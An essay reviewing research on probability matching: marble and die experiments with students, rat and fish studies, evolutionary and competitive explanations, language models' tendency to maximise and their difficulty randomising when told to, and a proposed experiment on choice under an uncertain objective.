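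Newberry and Ord think inconsistencies between choices are almost unavoidable for any rule that stops unlikely theories with huge stakes from dominating. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends partly on how bad such domination would be. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the later journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say that which is better is an open question.

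## Probability matching in animals, people and language models

Probability matching is common in nature, and Eysenbach and Levine took this as a sign that it helps creatures cope with uncertainty. Psychologists have studied matching since the early 1950s, and their experiments suggest more ordinary explanations. The participants, unlike the gardener, know that their goal is to guess right as often as possible.

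### How often people match

Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, asked 120 students to guess the colours of marbles from a bag. Half first watched 40 random draws, 30 green and 10 red, while the other half were only told these totals. All then guessed the colours of 20 more marbles, earning 50 cents for each correct one, without seeing the results. Some guessed one marble at a time, and others stated only how many of their 20 guesses would be green.

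The design tests whether people match because they are looking for patterns. Students cannot see a pattern if they learn only the totals, or use one if they only state a number.

Of the 102 students whose data Koehler and James kept, 46 matched exactly and 14 always guessed the more common colour. On a scale where 0 is matching and 1 is maximising, the average student scored 0.12. Matching was no more common among students who could look for patterns or use them.

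Koehler and James then described both strategies and asked the students which would win more money. Fifty students ranked maximising higher and 52 ranked matching higher. Of the 46 exact matchers, 18 (39%) now ranked maximising higher, but only one of the 14 maximisers switched to matching. A second study, in which students knew exactly what the bag contained but played for imaginary money, gave similar results, with 46 exact matchers and 11 maximisers.

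*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes a version with real coins. Ten pairs of cups, one green and one red in each pair, stand upside down on a table. For each pair, the experimenter has rolled a die with seven green sides and three red ones, and put a dollar coin under the cup of the colour that came up. More people maximised than matched, and over 40% of the matchers later said that maximising was the better strategy. When the experimenters asked people to compare the two strategies before playing, more of them maximised.

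Many matchers, then, had not thought of maximising, and they preferred it once someone pointed it out.

### Expectations, patterns and arithmetic

Koehler and James think that people match because the expected outcome comes to mind so easily. People who hear about ten rolls of the die expect about seven greens and three reds, so they guess seven greens and three reds. This answers the question of what will happen instead of the harder question of what to guess. To test this explanation, Koehler and James replaced the ten rolls with ten different games that had the same odds, such as spinning a wheel or drawing a ping-pong ball. People are less likely to think of different games as one sequence, and they matched less.

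Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, found two other reasons people match. Some people followed a shortcut called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a guess that was right and switching after one that was wrong. With only two colours, this means always guessing whichever colour came up last, so the player guesses green on 70% of rolls without thinking about probabilities. Other people were looking for patterns, and they were more likely to find one when it existed.

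A player who has found a perfect pattern also matches, since their guesses are always right and so include as many greens as the rolls do. Searching for a pattern may therefore be a good reason to match. Suppose a player matches for 50 rolls while looking for a pattern. If they find one, they follow it for the next 50 rolls, and if not, they always guess green. Over the 100 rolls, they will get about 79 guesses right if they find a pattern and 64 if they don't, compared with 70 for always guessing green. The search is worthwhile if the chance of finding a pattern is above 40%.

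But the player sees the result of every roll whatever they guess, so they could look for a pattern while guessing green every time. They would then get 85 right if they found one and 70 if they did not. Looking for patterns explains why some people match, but it does not justify matching. It also does not explain the students who matched when they could not see or use a pattern.

Some people also misjudge how well matching performs. In a series of online experiments, participants advised an imaginary player on ten spins of a wheel with seven green sections and three purple ones. They then predicted how many spins people would get right with each strategy. The correct averages are 5.8 for matching and 7 for maximising.

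| Participants in the first experiment | Prediction for matching | Prediction for maximising | Ranked maximising, matching and 50/50 guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who matched | 5.9 | 6.0 | 31% |
| Those who maximised | 5.2 | 6.9 | 76% |

The matchers seem to have thought that the choice of strategy hardly mattered. Poor arithmetic cannot fully explain their behavior, because in a later experiment most of the matchers who ranked the strategies correctly then matched again.

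How people enter their answers also affects how many of them match. In the first experiment, participants clicked on a colour for each spin, and 43% matched. In the second, they typed in two totals, and 62% matched. Typing totals may encourage people to think of the ten spins as a whole, which would be consistent with Koehler and James's explanation. Alternatively, some people in the first experiment may have clicked the same colour every time to save effort. A stable policy for dealing with uncertainty should not depend so much on how people enter their answers.

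### Pay, feedback and practice

Matching also becomes less common with experience. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave people large financial rewards, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. In each of three experiments, a large proportion came to choose the better option every time, and the rewards, feedback and training all contributed. Koehler and James add that most people began to maximise only after many hundreds of trials.

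Newell, Koehler and colleagues (2012), in *Probability matching in risky choice*, compared the effects of experience and a hint. They told 100 students that a simulated die had seven sides of one colour and three of the other, and paid them two cents for each correct guess over 300 rolls. Half the students first read a description of both strategies and said which would earn more. Independently of this, half saw the result of each roll.

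The hint helped immediately, but its effect did not last. In the first 50 rolls, students who had read it guessed the more common colour 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. In the last 50 rolls, the hint made no significant difference, but students who saw the results guessed the more common colour 87% of the time, compared with 78% for those who didn't. In an earlier experiment with 50 rolls of a real die, the hint helped but seeing the results did not, probably because there were too few rolls.

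The effect of feedback is surprising because the students already knew the odds. Newell and colleagues suggest that seeing results gradually reduces misconceptions and rewards good guesses. The improvement was useful but modest. Someone who guesses the more common colour 87% of the time is right on about 65% of rolls, compared with 61% at the lower rate and 70% for someone who always guesses it.

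These findings fit the idea that matching is a mistake people gradually correct. They also fit the idea that matching is a habit that is useful in other settings, and that people drop it when it doesn't help. We can't tell from choices in the die game which idea is right, so defenders of the second need to show where the habit is useful.

### Rats, fish and Yale students

Eysenbach and Levine say that cleverer animals match more, as one might expect if matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty. They cite Gallistel's 1990 book *The Organization of Learning* for their main example, in which Yale students nearly always matched and rats almost always maximised.

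Other accounts suggest that this was a classroom demonstration. The blog post *Rat 1, Yale students nil* quotes a New Yorker article by Louis Menand about an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock saw at Yale. Food appeared in random order in the two arms of a T-shaped maze, 60% of the time in the left arm and 40% in the right. A rat learned to go left almost every time and was correct on about 60% of trials. The students looked for patterns to predict where the food would appear, and were correct 52% of the time, which is the score that matching gives (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

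Language Log's *The texture of time* credits Gallistel with a demonstration, probably the same one, that rats sometimes seem smarter than Yale psychology students. On the Stack Exchange page *Solving T-shaped maze probability learning differences between rats and human*, someone searched for a scientific paper on the experiment, found none, and doubted that anyone had published it. The story involves one rat and one class, so it is weak evidence for a general claim about intelligence.

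Eysenbach and Levine's other examples suggest the opposite. Their list of animals that match includes ants, bees, fish, ducks and pigeons, and few people would rank all of these above rats. In experiments, mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, chose the better of two options about 70% of the time when it was rewarded 70% of the time. In similar experiments, rats and monkeys chose the better option almost every time.

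Even the fish matched only while the experimenters guided them to the rewarded option after each mistake. When the guidance stopped, their preference for the better option soon rose from 70% to 100%. The amount of matching therefore depends on the training as well as the species.

The evidence is mixed on whether people with greater cognitive ability match less. Koehler and James found that matchers scored lower than maximisers on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. They also cite studies in which people with higher cognitive ability maximised more. In other studies, people with more working memory maximised less, perhaps because matching over many trials takes more effort than repeating one choice. Eysenbach and Levine note that adults and older children match more than young children do.

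### The matching law

Many animal studies concern a different kind of matching, which psychologists call the matching law. Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* describes it as a tendency to divide time and effort among feeding places in proportion to the income from each. Newell and colleagues warn that the matching law does not predict probability matching in the die game.

Suppose a player guesses green on 70% of rolls, as often as it comes up. Green guesses produce 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 wins per roll on average and red guesses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so green accounts for about 84% of the wins but only 70% of the guesses. The matching law requires these shares to be equal, which happens in this game only if the player always guesses green or always guesses red. Since green is more likely to win on every roll, Newell and colleagues say that the law predicts maximising.

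The two also differ in what an animal can gain by spreading its visits. In the die game, a reward for one colour rules out a reward for the other, and nothing carries over to the next roll. In many animal studies, food may be at one place, both or neither. In some, it stays until the animal collects it, so a place the animal has neglected becomes worth a visit.

Suppose that, when empty, feeder A has a 70% chance of refilling each minute and feeder B has a 30% chance. An animal visits one feeder a minute. If it always visits A, it finds food 70% of the time. If it chooses at random, visiting A 70% of the time and B 30%, it finds food 71.5% of the time. But if it keeps visiting A four times and then B once, it finds food 76.8% of the time. This animal knows that it wants food and gains from visiting both feeders, but it gains more from a fixed rotation than from choosing at random.

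### Relatives who share the same luck

Literal matching does help in two settings. In 2011 Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo proposed an evolutionary explanation for one of them, where relatives all face the same luck.

Imagine birds that breed once and nest on either high or low ground. In wet years, which come 70% of the time, floods destroy every nest on low ground. In dry years, the nests on high ground fail for lack of water. Each bird with a successful nest leaves three young. Let *p* be the chance of a wet year and *f* the share of the lineage that nests on high ground. The lineage multiplies by 3*f* in a wet year and by 3(1 − *f*) in a dry one.

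Growth over many years depends on multiplying these numbers together, so we can add up their logarithms. In the long run a fraction *p* of the years are wet, and the average growth per year is

log 3 + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

The slope with respect to *f* is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = *p*. The lineage therefore grows fastest if 70% of its members nest on high ground, the same as the probability that high ground is right. Manski's planner divided patients by the same formula, but the logarithm in that case was an assumption about welfare, whereas here it comes from the way populations multiply.

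| Share nesting on high ground | Average young per bird in one year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.74 | × 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.98 | × 1.40 |
| 100% | 2.10 | Dies out in the first dry year |

A lineage that always nests on high ground has the most young on average because it has a small chance of growing into an enormous population. After ten years, it has an expected total of about 1,670 descendants per original bird, but a 97% chance of having none. In a typical decade, with seven wet years and three dry ones, a matching lineage ends with about 131 descendants per original bird.

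This result depends on all the birds having the same weather each year. If each nest had its own weather, the lineage would multiply by its average growth factor every year, and it would grow fastest if all the birds nested on high ground. Exact matching is also best only if a bird in the wrong place leaves no young. If it left one, the best share of birds on high ground would be 90%, and if it left two, 100%.

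Matching benefits the lineage but harms some of its members, since a bird that nests on low ground cuts its own chance of having young from 70% to 30%. The birds also don't need to choose at random, because the lineage would grow just as fast if each brood contained birds with fixed habits in the right proportions.

A student guessing the color of marbles is in a different position, because the student's relatives gain nothing from a guess of red, and a wrong guess loses 50 cents rather than ending the family line. An inherited tendency to match could still affect how people play. But if it were the main reason for matching, it would be surprising that people stop matching with practice and that rats and monkeys seem not to match.

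### Sharing a pond

Competition is the other setting where matching helps. If every animal goes to the richest feeding place, it becomes crowded, and a poorer one may offer more food per animal.

Suppose 30 ducks are on a pond where one person throws 20 pieces of bread a minute and another throws 10. If all the ducks gather around the first person, each gets two thirds of a piece a minute, and a duck that moved to the second would get all 10. Ducks keep gaining by moving until 20 are with the first person and 10 with the second. Each duck then gets one piece a minute, and one that moved from the second person to the first would get only 20/21 of a piece. Biologists call this the ideal free distribution. In general, *n*₁ and *n*₂ ducks get equal shares of food supplies *r*₁ and *r*₂ when

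*r*₁/*n*₁ = *r*₂/*n*₂,

so the numbers of ducks are in proportion to the food.

D. G. C. Harper reported in 1982 that mallards spread out roughly in proportion to the food when people threw bread at different rates. Researchers have found similar patterns in many other animals, including sparrows, cranes, deer and guppies. The animals may not need to calculate anything, since simulated ducks that followed simple rules for moving and avoiding collisions also spread out in proportion to the food.

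This arrangement serves each duck's interest, given where the others are. It does little for the flock, which would eat the same 30 pieces a minute with any split that left enough ducks in each place to catch the bread. The flock can also divide 2 to 1 without any duck dividing its time that way, since twenty ducks could always stay with the first person and ten with the second. Once the flock is split 2 to 1, a duck does about equally well in either place, so it has no reason to match that ratio itself. If too many ducks crowd around the first person, a newcomer should always go to the second.

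The die game can show how much competition is needed to favor probability matching. Suppose several players guess the same roll without consulting one another, and those who are right share a prize. If they all choose their guesses with the same odds and nobody could gain by changing their own, those odds depend on the number of players.

| Number of players | Chance of guessing green |
|---|---|
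| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 10 | 71% |
| Very many | 70% |

With two players, guessing green is better than guessing red even if the other player always guesses green, because half of a 70% chance is more than a full 30% chance. Matching is only approximately right, and only when there are many players.

Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, tested people in competitive games that rewarded either matching or maximising. Participants eventually adopted whichever strategy the game rewarded. Models in which people learned to avoid their competitors best described their choices. This is good evidence that matching can be a sensible response to rivals, and that people do not rely on a fixed habit of matching.

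### Language models in learning and betting tasks

Language models mostly do not copy the human tendency to match probabilities, even though they are trained on human writing. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks.

In one task, which closely resembles the die game, the player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets on the colour of the box that hides a gold coin. The split between colours ranges from 6–4 to 9–1. All five models chose the more common colour almost every time, whatever the split. People did so less reliably, especially when the split was 6–4.

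Players' scores depended on how much they bet as well as which colour they chose. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points at every split and had the highest totals. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30% and finished below the human players. People bet cautiously when the odds were close and bet more when the odds were good.

In the learning task, players drew cards from four decks and had to learn that two of them gave better rewards in the long run. All five models did better than people, and four came close to standard learning rules such as the upper-confidence-bound rule. By the last ten rounds, both people and models mostly used the two good decks, which were equally good on average. People divided their choices about evenly between these decks, while each model favoured one, so the extra variety in human play did not lower the average reward at that point.

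### Models that do not mix even when told to

A tendency to maximise is a drawback when someone wants a random choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six models could choose at random with the probabilities given in the prompt. Typically, Foster asked for one of two letters, the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and repeated each prompt many times, usually in a new conversation each time.

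When the six language models reasoned before answering, they nearly always chose a letter they had been told to choose three quarters of the time, even though they generate text by random sampling. Four of the six chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal. The other two, GPT-6 Luna and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and 46 of 3,840 replies, respectively.

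Foster also let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. A model could then, for example, choose the first letter if the number was below 0.25. The table shows how far, on average, each model's choices were from the stated probabilities.

| Model | Without random numbers | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
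| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 points | 1.0 points |

A model that always picked the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the probabilities were equal, would be off by 15.4 points. Even perfect randomising would be off by about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the other three, because Foster collected a limited number of replies. So with random numbers, all six models followed the instructions about as well as possible.

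Showing the models their previous choices was much less effective. With equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters between at least 80% of consecutive choices, far more often than a fair coin would. When the instructions gave a letter a 1/3 chance, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from random choice. It was filling a quota, so an opponent who knew its earlier choices could predict some of the later ones.

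Foster's other experiment used a game that puts predictable players at a disadvantage. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match.

| Row's choice | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Row gets $80, Column $10 | Row gets $10, Column $20 |
| Bottom | Row gets $10, Column $20 | Row gets $20, Column $10 |

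If Row always chooses Top to try for the $80 prize, Column will choose Right and Row will get $10. If Row chooses Top half the time, Column has no reason to prefer either side. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Column chooses Left one time in eight, and Row gets $18.75 on average. Row's correct odds stay at 50/50 however large the top prize is, so choosing in proportion to reward is wrong here too.

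Without random numbers, the models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when it carried this large prize. In an earlier study by Goeree and Holt, people chose it 96% of the time. Some models worked out the right odds but then settled on a single action. Gemma 4 did this in all 16 of the replies that Foster sampled.

Access to random numbers helped only the models that used them. Claude Haiku 5.5 requested a random number in nearly every game, and its choices came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 requested one in only 7% of the games with the larger prizes. An opponent who had studied a model's past choices could still have earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium amount against four of the six models.

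Several of the rules for uncertain agents, including the square-root rule and a lottery between moral theories, require choosing each option with a specific probability. On this evidence, a language model that tried to follow one of these rules unaided would probably just choose the most likely option. To follow the rule, it would need a source of random numbers and an instruction to use it.

### What the standard task leaves out

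Players in the marble, die, cup and box games know that they want the money, so these games do not test how people act when they are unsure of their objective. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem also gives no reason to match in these games, because it applies only when the goal stays the same from one trial to the next.

People's guesses in the die game are closer to maximising than the square-root rule, the habit the theorem would justify, would make them. The rule would have people guess green on only about 60% of rolls. Exact matchers guess it on 70%, and the groups in Newell and colleagues' longer experiment averaged 77% or more. This weakens the argument that people bring to the game a habit that serves them well with hidden goals.

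The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. Natural selection could have produced matching, since shared luck and competition can each favour it. But a bird whose nest might flood and a duck competing for bread are not unsure of their goals. If matching evolved in such settings, its success there is no evidence about how to act when unsure of one's own goals.

### An experiment with an unknown objective

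A direct test would give people a goal they are unsure of and let them choose the odds. Suppose a participant must send tea or coffee to a stranger, knowing that 80 of the 100 possible recipients want tea and 20 want coffee. The participant sets the odds of sending tea, anywhere from 0% to 100%, on a wheel that a computer then spins. The chosen odds would show whether people mean to randomise, which a series of separate guesses cannot show.

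The experimenters could then vary the task in three ways:

- **One gift.** The participant gets $20 if the gift is right. The best setting is 100% tea.
- **A new recipient for every spin.** The computer spins the wheel 100 times, each time for a different recipient, and pays 20 cents for each success. The best setting is still 100% tea.
- **The same recipient until the gift is right.** The computer keeps spinning with the same odds. The participant starts with $20 and loses 10 cents for each failure. The best setting is now close to the square-root rule, which gives tea 67% of the time.

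In the last version, the rules lead to clearly different settings.

| Rule | Chance of tea | Average number of spins until success |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier gift | 100% | Infinite, because one recipient in five never gets coffee |
| Matching | 80% | 2 |
| Square-root chances | 67% | 1.8 |
| Equal chances | 50% | 2 |

If people had a well-adapted response to hidden goals, they would choose 100% in the first two versions and about 67% in the third. If they copied the proportions they had heard, they would choose about 80% in all three. The difference between 1.8 and 2 spins is worth only two cents, so the settings people choose would be more informative than their winnings.

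Another group would be unsure of a fact instead. They would know that the recipient wants tea, but not which of two unmarked boxes contains it. There would be an 80% chance that it is in the first box, and the odds and payments would be the same as before. If doubt about the objective makes people randomise, the two groups should choose different settings.

In some of the single-gift trials, the experimenters should also offer a mixed box of tea and coffee, worth $17 whichever drink the recipient wants, compared with an average of $16 for tea. Someone who turned down the mixed box to spin the wheel would show a taste for randomising, not for hedging. Finally, participants should see what each setting earns on average and have a chance to change theirs, as Koehler and James's matchers could have done with their guesses.

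Moral doubt would need a different design, because no recipient can reveal which moral theory is right. People could state their credences in two moral views, then set the wheel for a real donation to one of two charities. Experimenters could compare the settings with the credences and ask how much people would pay to use the wheel instead of choosing directly. Foster mentions an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of people paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. A similar willingness to pay here would show that some people want chance to decide when they are morally unsure.
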